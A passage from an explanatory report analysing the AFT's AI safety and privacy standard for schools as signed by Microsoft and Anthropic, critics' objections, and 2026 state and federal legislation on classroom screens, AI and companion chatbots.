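Parents get less than Fairplay's campaigners wanted. When the law requires a parent's consent for a child under 13, the district must obtain it if Microsoft only processes data on the district's behalf, as the company says it does. Microsoft must provide a way to record which children have consent. It must also give families a plain-language guide to its products by December 6, but neither families nor districts can enforce that promise.

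### Companions, decisions and new features

Microsoft may not give school users companion-style features, meaning those it designs to simulate friendship, foster emotional dependence or keep a pupil engaged for longer than the task requires. This is the only one of Weingarten's three age limits that appears in the contract, where it applies to pupils of all ages. But the ban covers only Microsoft's educational products, not the companion apps that children use at home.

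The rules on human oversight are looser than New York City's. They bar AI systems from making decisions for teachers or students without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval. A program could therefore suggest an essay grade if the teacher can check and change it, whereas New York bars staff from grading with AI.

The contract also lists uses of AI that educators should avoid with "no exceptions," including grading without review, disciplinary decisions, special education placement and emotional assessment. Microsoft doesn't have to prevent any of these uses, and the academy only promises to teach educators not to do them.

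Software updates worried Chancellor Samuels in New York, and districts get more control over them. Microsoft must notify a district before activating a feature that collects new kinds of data or materially changes how the AI works, and the district's administrators can switch the feature off. Features that act for a student outside Microsoft's systems, such as by sending a message or buying something, must be off unless the district turns them on.

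### A breach, from notice to damages

The contract relies on outside auditors to catch problems early. Microsoft must hold or be working toward several independent security and privacy certifications, have outsiders test its defenses every year, and show the academy the audit reports on request. It doesn't yet have the certification for managing AI systems and aims to get it by December 31, 2027, about two-thirds of the way through the contract's two-year term.

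In a hypothetical case where the defenses fail, Microsoft finds signs at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that an outsider has opened files in which teachers in one district described pupils' reading problems. The district had added the standard's terms to its contract the previous November.

Microsoft has 72 hours to notify the district, so the deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. Microsoft can't wait until it is certain, because a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the 72-hour period. The first notice can be incomplete if it lists what Microsoft is still investigating, but Microsoft must follow it with updates.

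Three weeks later, the investigators find that one of Microsoft's subcontractors let staff into the system with only a password. The contract requires a second form of identification, and Microsoft is responsible for its subcontractors, so the company has broken its agreement with the district. (If it had followed every security rule and a hacker had got in anyway, the district's case would be much weaker.)

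Microsoft fixes the login within days, so the district probably can't cancel its contract over the incident. It can cancel only for serious breaches that the company fails to fix. But it can still seek compensation. If it spent $30,000 on lawyers and letters to families and $70,000 on identity monitoring for the children, it could claim $100,000.

Whether the district would get the money depends on the rest of its contract. The standard sets no fines or minimum payment, and gives the district only the remedies available under its own agreement or the law. If that agreement capped Microsoft's liability at $50,000, the district could lose half its claim. The families have no claim under the standard and would have to rely on other laws.

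The academy has a separate, slower route. It has to give Microsoft a reasonable time to fix the problem, and can't expel the company for unfinished repairs while Microsoft is working on them diligently. If they disagree, senior representatives must confer first. Only then can the academy or the AFT remove Microsoft from the standard and announce it publicly, normally after giving the company five business days to comment. Either could go to court sooner to stop serious, ongoing harm.

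In the fact sheet, Microsoft summarizes this process as a duty to fix violations "or AI use is paused or ended," which makes it sound quicker than it is. Smith wanted the agreement to "have teeth." It can be enforced, but mostly by districts that have added the terms and can afford a lawyer.

### Telemetry and other gaps

The contract lets Microsoft keep telemetry, or technical data about how people use a product, after removing anything that identifies them. Microsoft may use it to fix bugs and make "product improvements," but not to train generative models, profile pupils or target advertising. For example, if telemetry showed that most pupils quit an exercise after the third hint, Microsoft could redesign the exercise but couldn't use the same data to train the model behind it.

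Sparks pointed out that removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity. In her example, a teacher uploads notes on reading help, some of it for pupils with a particular type of dyslexia. One pupil uploads an essay about a family fight on vacation in Maine, and the writing shows signs of that dyslexia. Then another teacher asks the AI to help write a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce right after a trip to Maine. Together, these details could reveal the child's identity and disability, and the parents' divorce. Studies have found that current AI models can often identify people from supposedly anonymous data in this way, though none used student data.

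The example is a weaker objection to this contract than it first appears, because an essay and a teacher's request are protected data, which Microsoft may not train on even with names removed. The contract's definition of telemetry also excludes data that someone could reasonably trace to a pupil. But Microsoft decides first what counts as traceable, and a district would have trouble checking that decision because Microsoft's required reports cover protected data, not telemetry.

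The exclusion of general-purpose products could matter more in an ordinary classroom. The contract doesn't cover software for productivity, communication, search or cloud computing, even when schools buy it, unless Microsoft designed it primarily for education. The standard would protect a sixth grader using a Microsoft program built for schools, but might not protect the same student asking the same question of a general AI assistant in a word processor. The definition includes individual "features," so a teaching tool inside a general product may be covered. Other contracts and privacy laws still apply to the excluded software.

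The definition also seems to leave out products that other companies build on a signatory's AI and sell to schools. Khanmigo, for example, would be covered only if Khan Academy also signed the standard.

The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can end it early with 60 days' notice. A district that had already adopted the terms would presumably keep them until its own contract ran out.

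Sloppy drafting causes a smaller problem, which is that two clauses conflict over how long Microsoft must report data breaches. Sparks describes the duty as permanent, and one clause does extend it for as long as Microsoft holds the data, but another ends it after two years at most. If a district left Microsoft in June 2027 and someone stole its old files in July 2029, only the first clause would require notice. Microsoft normally has to delete data within 180 days of a district's request, so the conflict should matter only for files it has to keep longer, for example because of a lawsuit.

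### Anthropic's agreement in November

On November 10, Anthropic became the second company to sign. According to AFT (2026), Anthropic's agreement makes the standards enforceable in thousands of schools. Anthropic signed its own copy of the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), and the definitions, the two-year term and the ban on training match Microsoft's almost word for word. The agreement therefore has the same allowance for telemetry and exclusion of general-purpose products. It should cover Claude for Teachers, but it probably doesn't cover a teacher's use of an ordinary Claude account.

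The union said the agreement rests on three principles: Anthropic may use student data only for authorized educational purposes, educators stay in charge of important decisions, and the company must explain in plain language how its products work and what their limitations are. Because Anthropic signed version 1.0 of the same ten-principle standard, the 72-hour notice and the ban on companion features presumably apply to it too.

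The agreements differ mainly in what they cover and how they reach districts.

| | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 9 | November 10 |
| Main products | Generative AI made for schools | Claude for Teachers |
| Who uses them | Pupils and staff, as the district decides | Educators only |
| Existing district contracts | District adds the terms, from November 1 | Terms apply automatically, according to the AFT |
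| Limit on AI for elementary pupils | None | None announced, but pupils can't use the product |
| Company's share of the academy's $23 million | $12.5 million | $500,000 |

Automatic coverage would be an advantage because many districts will never ask for it. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which is based on the union's announcement, reports that the standard automatically applies to districts that already have agreements for Claude for Teachers. Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, also reports that the terms cover existing agreements and took effect the same day. But Anthropic's copy of the standard, like Microsoft's, refers to customers who have "opted in." A careful district would ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that it is covered.

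Because only educators use Claude for Teachers, the agreement protects children mostly by limiting how Anthropic can use the data adults upload about them. For example, a third-grade teacher whose district has an agreement might give Claude 25 reading records to sort the class into groups. Anthropic may use the records for that task but can't sell them or train a model on them, and the district controls how long Anthropic keeps them. The teacher remains responsible for deciding which group each child joins.

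If someone stole those records, the district's position would resemble the one in the Microsoft example, except that canceling would cost Anthropic no subscription revenue, because it gives districts the product free. Damages and bad publicity would be more serious threats to Anthropic.

Anthropic's own terms require faster deletion than Microsoft's contract. Anthropic promises to delete its copies of a district's data within 30 days after the district leaves, unless the law requires it to keep them. Microsoft has up to 180 days after a district asks for deletion.

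Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on socially beneficial uses of AI, said protecting teachers' work is possible only if "teachers, students and school systems trust us." The contract doesn't address whether the product makes teachers better at their jobs. When the product launched, one commentator who had tried similar chatbots, but not this one, told Education Week that such chatbots can help skilled teachers a little but "risk de-skilling newer teachers."

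### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI is the academy's second-largest funder, and the union clearly expected it to sign. The Microsoft contract's provision on companies that don't store conversations uses one of OpenAI's services as an example. In September, Weingarten said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "expressed willingness" to make such an agreement and that she hoped they would sign soon. Anthropic told Fortune it looked forward to continuing to work with the AFT. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment, and it doesn't seem to have announced an agreement or explained the delay since then.

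Google wasn't part of these talks. KEYT, a California television station, noted in August that the AFT was working with the other three companies on privacy standards and training but not with Google, which has its own AI training for teachers. Google doesn't appear to have signed the standard by December.

This is a large gap, because many pupils already have Google's Gemini on their Chromebooks. KEYT reported that Utah's education board had made a deal to bring it to every K-12 school in the state. Weingarten wants the terms to become "an industry standard," but for now they don't cover two of the companies whose chatbots pupils are most likely to encounter.

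### No limit for elementary schools

Microsoft's contract doesn't ban student-facing AI in any grade, and neither the union nor Anthropic has announced a ban in their agreement. Microsoft must let districts turn its products on or off by grade, age and purpose, with the option of stricter settings for children under 13. It would comply with the standard whether a district turned everything off through fifth grade, in line with the AFT's position, or turned the same products on for kindergartners.

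On the day Weingarten announced the contract, she also defended the moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles. She told reporters that schools had to get back to building children's ability to learn "without the cognitive offloading," according to K-12 Dive. She didn't present the contract as a substitute for the age limits, and the two policies can coexist, since the contract is most useful in districts that give young pupils AI against the union's advice. In New York, where pupils through eighth grade can't use generative AI, the contract mainly protects information that teachers enter.

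Microsoft's signature alone didn't satisfy Mulgrew, who was clearer than he had been a week earlier about what should happen before New York lifts its moratorium. He told Sparks that teachers with AI training should first review the products, and he told Gioino that those teachers should decide what is suitable at each grade level. This standard is closer to the mayor's than his earlier demand for safeguards was, because teachers can judge whether a product helps children learn as well as whether it protects their data.

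The contract requires Microsoft to pay, by September 2027, for an independent, peer-reviewed study of how well AI products used in schools work for different groups of pupils. The academy or an academic institution will choose the researchers, and Microsoft can't edit or delay their findings. Weingarten's proposed research consortium would take no industry money, so this is a compromise, though a fairly strict one. The study will be about fairness and accessibility, so it may show that a program understands some children's speech worse than others' without showing whether any of them learned to read faster.

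### Fairplay's complaint

Fairplay, the group behind the call for a five-year pause, praised the unions for the Microsoft deal but criticized the deal. Its director, Josh Golin, said the unions "should never have been in this position in the first place," according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. He wanted industry-wide laws that attorneys general could enforce and that would give individuals the right to sue.

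Golin said schools were "not in a position" to enforce such contracts, and the hypothetical breach shows why he has a point. A district with 800 pupils is unlikely to sue Microsoft over $20,000, and its families can't sue under the contract. An attorney general could act for every affected child in the state.

Weingarten largely agrees with Golin about the law. She said in September that the union would "keep fighting" for state and federal rules, and in November she hoped to see the safeguards "embedded in law" one day, according to Modan. They differ over whether a contract helps in the meantime. Golin feared that the contract would "hoodwink policymakers" into thinking they needn't restrict AI in schools. That could happen, but legislators could also copy the contract's clauses, which would be easier than writing their own.

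Golin's other objection was that the deal avoids "the most important question of all," whether pupils should use AI in school. The contract does avoid it, but the criticism is unfair to the union, which had answered that question for elementary schools in May. Golin also overstated his case by saying there was no evidence that AI products teach children effectively. The Nigerian trial found lasting gains among secondary students, although nobody has shown the same for young children.

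### A deal with the union's funder

The harshest criticism came from the far left. In the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), Renae Cassimeda argued that the union's leaders had formed a partnership with the technology companies and the state and were presenting it to teachers and parents as child protection. Microsoft pays for more than half of the academy's budget, and the academy is the only party on the schools' side of the contract. Cassimeda also complained that the union's members hadn't voted on the deal. Delegates to the AFT's July convention had voted to campaign for the ten-point plan seven weeks before Weingarten signed the contract.

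Cassimeda is right that the contract excludes general-purpose products, protects only districts that ask for the protections, and expires after two years. Cassimeda is also mostly right that the strictest rules on grading and discipline apply to teachers. But the conclusion that the union has agreed to "police its own members on the company's behalf" goes too far, because Microsoft has binding duties of its own, including the ban on training and the limits on monitoring pupils.

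The AFT doesn't seem to have replied to the article. It usually answers such criticism by saying that it approached the companies and that it controls what the academy teaches. Weingarten said of the contract that the union had acted "because no one else, including the federal government, has stepped up," and the AFT says the negotiations were intense and lasted months.

Some of the clauses support that account. A company that was only buying an endorsement would probably not have agreed to fund research it can't edit, or to post a notice on its own website if the academy expels it. But Microsoft also got terms it would have wanted, such as the exclusion of its general products, the use of telemetry and an easy exit. The result looks like an ordinary negotiated contract, weaker than the "iron-clad" agreement Weingarten described.

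No contract would satisfy some critics, even one with better privacy terms. Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, who criticized the academy in firstfish months before Microsoft signed, argued that "there isn't a way to use AI ethically" because companies build their models on plagiarized work.

Enforcement is the more practical worry. The academy presents the standard as a "seal of excellence" and shares the power to revoke it with the AFT. If Microsoft broke the rules, the academy would have to decide whether to expel its largest funder. The conflict is much weaker with Anthropic, which provides about 2 percent of the budget. Districts can enforce their own contracts without the academy's permission, which limits the damage if the academy is too lenient. The union could reduce the conflict by letting people with no stake in the academy's funding, such as parents or outside privacy lawyers,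 decide whether a company has broken the standard.

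## Lawmakers in the states and in Washington

Several states had already passed binding rules when Weingarten spoke on May 27, and those rules mostly limit screens. Josh Golin prefers such rules to contracts. No state seems to have banned student-facing AI in elementary schools, and no state or federal lawmaker appears to have tied a bill, vote or hearing to Weingarten's speech.

### Utah's law

Utah passed the most detailed law, H.B. 273. Sixty-eight House members voted for it, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it on March 18, ten weeks before the speech, according to FastDemocracy's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026). Jones and Beam attributed the state's ban on screens through third grade to S.B. 267, but the grade limits are in H.B. 273. Cox signed both, along with other bills on children and technology, and called them a "commonsense step to protect our kids" in the Utah Governor's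 Office's *Gov. Cox signs 72 bills in the 2026 General Legislative Session* (2026).

The limits may not apply in Utah classrooms until after this school year. The Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) required the state education board to post a model policy before December 1, 2026. Districts have until July 1, 2027, to adopt it or write their own with a similar structure. The state's version becomes the default for any district that does neither.

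Through third grade, the policy must ban classroom screen time except for computer science and state tests. From fourth through sixth grade, pupils may use school technology only for a defined academic purpose, with a teacher supervising directly. Neither group may take school devices home or get homework that requires the internet. Middle school pupils may take a device home only if a parent agrees in writing, while high school pupils may take one home unless a parent objects. These limits do not apply to technology in a pupil's formal disability plan.

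The ban for the youngest pupils applies only to screen time, which legislators defined as time on a device without instruction, guidance or interaction from school staff. It covers a second grader working through a reading program alone, but not one whose teacher guides them through it. Weingarten's plan would normally rule out both uses.

Utah is also much less strict about AI. Its model policy must limit pupils to AI tools the district has approved, and bar them from using generative AI for schoolwork unless a teacher authorizes it for a specific purpose. Schools must tell parents in writing when they use generative AI for instruction. Teachers may not let generative AI grade work on its own or decide a pupil's placement or discipline.

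A third-grade teacher in Provo could therefore use an approved AI tutor to guide a small group through fractions, which the AFT would forbid. But the teacher couldn't leave one of those children alone with a spelling game on a tablet, which the AFT would allow from third grade. The policy must also encourage "a reduction in student and educator workload" through AI. That may be sensible for teachers, but for pupils it is uncomfortably close to the cognitive offloading Weingarten warned about.

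### Which states acted

Klein reported in September that seven states, both red and blue, had enacted laws on school-issued devices and digital tools, but didn't name them. Whiteboard Advisors' *Screen Time Legislation Is Moving Fast. Here’s What’s Actually Enacted* (2026) names six, all of which had acted by May 19.

| State | What the 2026 law does | Rules on pupils' AI |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Sets grade-by-grade limits through a model policy | Approved tools only, with a teacher's authorization for generative AI |
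| Iowa | Caps digital instruction at 60 minutes a day, kindergarten to grade 5 | None reported |
| Tennessee | Makes districts put teacher-led lessons first and limit devices through grade 5 | None reported |
| Alabama | Orders screen standards for childcare, prekindergarten and kindergarten | None reported |
| Virginia | Requires lessons on screen use and addictive devices | None reported |
| Maine | Commissions a study of classroom technology | None, though the study covers AI |

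The seventh state could be Vermont, where SIIA testified against device limits in April. *Burbio School Tracker 6/23* (Roche, 2026) counted eleven states by late June, adding Vermont, Indiana and New Mexico to the six but leaving two unnamed. Vermont's new rules cover vendors and include a registry of products and reviews of whether they work.

Accounts of New Mexico's measure conflict. Roche describes a study, while the *K-12 Leader's Guide to State Screen Time Legislation* describes a one-hour daily limit through fifth grade. The guide, published by Linewize, a company that sells software to schools, also says the measure didn't need the governor's signature, which suggests it is a request to schools rather than a binding law.

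Of the six laws, only those of Utah, Iowa and Tennessee restrict what happens in elementary classrooms beyond kindergarten. Even Iowa's cap, the simplest, has exceptions for special education, assessments and computer science, according to Stateline's *States move to limit classroom screen time* (2026). The cap also treats all digital instruction alike, so an Iowa fourth grader could spend the whole hour it allows with an AI tutor.

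Stricter bills failed elsewhere. Oklahoma's House unanimously passed a 60-minute daily cap for prekindergarten through fifth grade, but the bill stalled in the Senate after SIIA called it an "unfunded mandate." In Missouri, a bill requiring districts to write their own screen policies passed the House 143–10 and then ran out of time in the Senate.

### Laws on AI in the classroom

States have passed more laws on classroom AI than that table suggests, but most of them are meant to help pupils learn about it. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers 71 bills in 27 states, 11 of which had become law by June 10. Alabama will make a computer science course that includes AI a graduation requirement for every student. Virginia set up a program to fund and evaluate new uses of AI in schools. Idaho and Maryland ordered statewide guidance that districts must follow. The tracker doesn't give signing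 dates, so a governor may have signed one or two of these laws just after the speech, but legislators must have written them before it.

Oklahoma's S.B. 1734 comes closest to the AFT's subject. It requires every district to adopt a written AI policy before the 2027–28 school year and lets parents keep their children off student-facing AI without academic penalty. The opt-out addresses Fairplay's complaint that some schools had refused or punished such requests, but it leaves the decision to each family, unlike Weingarten's proposed age limit.

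A South Carolina proposal, H.B. 5253, would go further by requiring written consent before a child uses AI. It would also let parents sue for damages, a right that Golin wanted and the Microsoft contract doesn't offer. FutureEd lists the bill as under consideration.

*US states set new limits on AI use in classrooms* (Miller, 2026) found in late August that the AI laws had drawn little formal opposition from industry. That fits what the laws require, since a company can more easily accept a rule that a teacher must check its software's grades than a cap on how long children may use the software. SIIA fought such a cap in Oklahoma.

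### Robert Carroll's bill in New York

The state bill most like the AFT's demand predates the speech. Assemblymember Robert Carroll, a Brooklyn Democrat, introduced A.9190 on November 3, 2025. The bill, *An Act to amend the education law* (New York State Assembly, 2025), would prohibit AI in classrooms before ninth grade, though teachers and administrators could still use it for planning and paperwork.

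Carroll's bill defines AI very broadly, to include any machine-based system that "makes decisions based on algorithms." That covers a quiz that picks harder questions after a correct answer and, arguably, a spell checker. New York City's moratorium is limited to generative AI and would allow both. Carroll's bill also refers to "schools" without specifying public schools, so it might apply to the ten-year-olds at Alpha School, whom the city's rules don't cover.

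The bill's exceptions are less clear. AI could still be used "for diagnostic purposes or explicit instruction interventions for students with disabilities," and the last four words might apply to both exceptions or only to the second. Carroll described the exceptions in a message to constituents without mentioning disabilities (New York State Assembly, 2026). Under that interpretation, a first-grade teacher could use Amira to test the whole class's reading, but to tutor only some of the children, if any.

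The Assembly sent the bill to its Education Committee on the day Carroll introduced it. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A09190* (2025) showed no further action in late June, after the legislature had adjourned for the year. Bills from the 2025–26 session lapse when it ends, so Carroll would have to reintroduce it in January. Meanwhile, the mayor has put a narrower version into effect for the city's pupils for one year, without a vote by the state legislature.

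### Chatbot laws after May 27

Lawmakers moved faster on companion chatbots. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed H.B. 1263 on May 29, two days after the speech and too soon for the bill to have been a response to it. Developers must tell minors that they are talking to a machine, and may not offer them points or rewards for staying longer, according to The Gazette's *Governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026). They must also take "reasonable measures" against sexual content and block features that mimic intimacy. The law regulates the chatbots, whereas Weingarten proposed banning them for children. The Miami Herald, carrying a *Denver Post* story, reported that concern about several young people's suicides motivated the law.

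New York's legislature went further a week later, on June 5, when the Assembly unanimously passed a bill the Senate had approved a few days before. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would bar chatbot operators from offering minors simulated companionship, unsupervised therapy or sexual content, and from keeping their data. Operators would have to check users' ages, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains, and the state attorney general would enforce the law.

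This bill is the closest any legislature has come to one of the AFT's three age limits, and unlike a school rule, it would apply at home. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who later criticized New York City's AI pilots, had been working on it before Weingarten spoke. Bores justified the bill by citing the death of a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT. The Business Council of New York State objected in a memo dated May 9 that the bill defined chatbots so broadly that it would shut minors out of essential online tools. Governor Kathy Hochul still had to sign the bill, and in June her office said only that she would review it.

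The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, said that large technology companies had "killed or gutted" similar bills in state after state. According to Bores, the New York bill faced strong opposition from technology and business groups. Technology companies evidently have more to lose from rules on chatbots that millions of children use at home than from a school policy on grading.

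In August, Shelley Mayer, who chairs the New York State Senate's education committee, was sponsoring a bill to stop schools from using humanoid robots as teachers. Whittaker (2026) reported that she and other senators were reacting to a plan by the school district in Salamanca, New York, to put one in its science and technology classes. The bill therefore seems not to have been a response to the AFT, although Weingarten had mocked Melania Trump's enthusiasm for such robots in May.

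In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI safeguards and auditors. For *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins*, Wickham (2026) asked Newsom's office what the laws would mean for classrooms and got no answer.

### The Senate hearing in June

On June 16, less than three weeks after the speech, a Senate education subcommittee held a hearing on AI in schools and questioned Joshua Jones, who runs the training company QuantHub; Erin Mote of InnovateEDU; and Cynthia Marten, Delaware's education secretary. The chair, Republican Tommy Tuberville of Alabama, showed no interest in a ban. "The question isn't whether it's coming," he said in his opening statement, which his office published in *Tuberville Leads HELP Subcommittee Hearing on AI in K-12 Education*. He also asked how schools could keep students from depending on AI instead of learning to think.

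The AFT could agree with most of what the witnesses said, though none of them seems to have proposed an age limit. *At U.S. Senate Hearing, a Call for AI That Protects ‘Human Judgment’* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that they mostly asked for teacher training. Mote wanted federal money for it, and Jones warned that lessons about AI now go out of date within months. Marten said "You have to test the vendor claims" and described a Delaware program in which teachers try out AI products and report whether pupils learn more.

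The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, cited research that found 84 percent of high school students use generative AI for schoolwork. That is a good reason for Congress to take an interest, but the figure doesn't cover elementary school students. Legis1 (2026) mentioned Weingarten's change of position in its account of the hearing but quoted no senator on it. It also misreported the AFT's AI limit as ending at second grade.

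The hearing's most concrete result was a planned Government Accountability Office (GAO) study of AI in K-12 schools. Tuberville, Blunt Rochester and Democrat Tim Kaine requested it in early June, and the GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, agreed to start soon. The senators wanted the study to cover learning, teachers' preparation and special education, including AI-drafted disability plans.

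The GAO's study will be independent of the industry, as Weingarten wanted research to be. But the GAO usually reviews existing evidence and interviews officials, so it is unlikely to run the trial of AI tutors that elementary schools need.

### Federal bills

In October 2025, before the AFT's call, members of both parties introduced the federal bill closest to one of the union's demands, a ban on companion chatbots for children. An expert told Education Week that this was unusual because Congress normally requires parents' consent instead of banning a technology outright. It was unclear whether the ban would also cover chatbots that offer career advice or mental health support. Weingarten's demand is similarly unclear about whether a school counseling chatbot counts as a companion.

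Other federal bills would bring more AI into schools. Blunt Rochester and two Republicans, Jon Husted and Bill Cassidy, proposed a bill in September 2025 to help states write academic standards for AI. Representative Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill in 2026 to fund teacher training and give states and districts control over AI literacy lessons. As Legis1 describes them, neither bill sets a minimum age.

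### The tech tax and the "AWOL" Democrats

No member of Congress seems to have publicly endorsed or attacked the ten-point plan. Senator Bernie Sanders is the closest to an ally. According to AFT, he and Weingarten appeared together in April to urge Congress to regulate AI, but she had not yet proposed any age limits.

Lawmakers don't seem to have responded to the tech tax either. Weingarten wanted it to help pay for rising energy bills, environmental damage and lost jobs, which she put at 16,000 a month, but she didn't suggest a rate or estimate how much the tax would raise. It was also unclear whether the tax would apply to data processing or to earnings, which would affect different companies. Lawmakers therefore had no specific proposal to support or oppose, and that may be the only reason they didn't respond.

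She had been blunter about politicians. She mostly criticized the Trump administration, but she also said that too few Democratic leaders speak clearly about public education, and that too many want to revive high-stakes testing, are pushing privatization or "are frankly AWOL" from efforts to improve public schools. She named nobody, which made the charge easy to ignore, and no Democratic lawmaker appears to have answered it.

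### Mixed signals from the Trump administration

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for AI throughout K-12 education, including training for teachers. In May 2026, the Computer Science Teachers Association began an $11 million project, funded by the National Science Foundation under that order, to help schools teach computer science and AI skills.

That same month, the Surgeon General's office recommended that schools limit screen time to improve pupils' concentration, learning and health. Weingarten cited the warning in her speech, so it can't have been a response to her. Later in the summer, Kirsten Baesler of the Education Department urged schools to ask whether a product has "educational value" instead of just counting minutes. Her advice is closer to the industry's "screen value" argument than to the Surgeon General's recommendation.

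A school could follow all three by teaching teenagers about AI, keeping young children mostly off screens and buying only software that helps pupils learn. They conflict over whether a first grader should use an AI reading program for 20 minutes a day. The Surgeon General's advice counts against it, Baesler's depends on whether the program works, and the president's order favors bringing AI into the classroom. The advice doesn't bind districts, and the order works mainly through federal programs and grants, so the district or the state decides.

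Another Trump order, from December 2025, could matter more to state lawmakers because it seeks to block states from regulating AI. David Sacks, then the administration's AI adviser, said it would push back only on "the most onerous examples" and wouldn't oppose "kid safety" measures, Legis1 reported. The chatbot laws in Colorado and New York could reasonably be called kid safety measures. A state's rules for its own public schools should be even less likely to be challenged, since they govern classrooms and not AI companies' other business.

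### Why support crosses party lines

In at least 17 states, lawmakers from both parties introduced or supported bills in 2026 to limit school technology, let parents opt out of it or restrict AI, according to Education Week's *Welcome to the ‘Funky’ Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate* (2026). Politicians have made different arguments that support reducing screen use in the early grades. Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas argued at a January hearing that school devices had worsened teenagers' mental health and lowered their results, and appealed to what parents "intuitively know." Mayor Mamdani, a democratic socialist, objects to companies profiting from children.

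Bans on phones in school had also shown lawmakers that such rules are popular and fairly cheap. Utah's legislature attached no money to H.B. 273. The lack of research also worries people who disagree about most other things. Lance Izumi, of the free-market Pacific Research Institute in California, told Wickham that slowing AI's introduction "makes sense" until somebody has tracked its long-term effects on students. Weingarten makes much the same argument for caution with young children.

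Lawmakers agree much less on a remedy. Education Week (2026) reported concern in both parties at the January hearing, but no consensus even on whether Congress should attach limits to E-Rate, the largest federal fund for school internet connections. Klein described Mamdani as in sync with Utah's Republican legislature, which is true of screens for the youngest children. But Utah lets supervised third graders use generative AI, and New York City doesn't.

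Partisanship may also explain why nobody credits the AFT. A Republican who wants fewer screens in kindergarten has little to gain from quoting a union president who accuses their party of undermining public schools.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Tuberville and Cruz will lose their chairmanships, and Democrats will decide which hearings to hold. They could ask about the education research money that Weingarten accuses the administration of withholding. They could also call Education Secretary Linda McMahon before the Senate education committee over plans to move parts of the department elsewhere. Blunt Rochester had already wanted the Republican chair to do so, according to Capitol Releases.

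Passing a law is harder because Trump can veto any bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Of the AFT's demands, a ban on companion chatbots has the best chance, because it already has Republican support and the administration says it won't oppose child-safety rules. The tech tax has the least chance of passing. Democrats will run the House, where tax bills start, but they would first have to agree on what to tax. They would then need the signature of Trump, whom Weingarten accuses of taking the tech industry's money for a White House ballroom.

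A national age limit for classroom AI seems unlikely under either party. Congress usually leaves such decisions to states and districts, and Blunt Rochester's bill would help states teach about AI.

The fate of bills on screens and AI in elementary schools will depend mostly on the state legislatures that meet in early 2027. As of early December, no bill for those sessions that includes the AFT's limit on elementary AI seems to have attracted notice. Whiteboard Advisors named Missouri the state to watch because its screen bill had broad bipartisan support and failed for lack of time. If the bill returns in the same form, it would require each district to write a screen policy but let the district decide how much AI a third grader may use.
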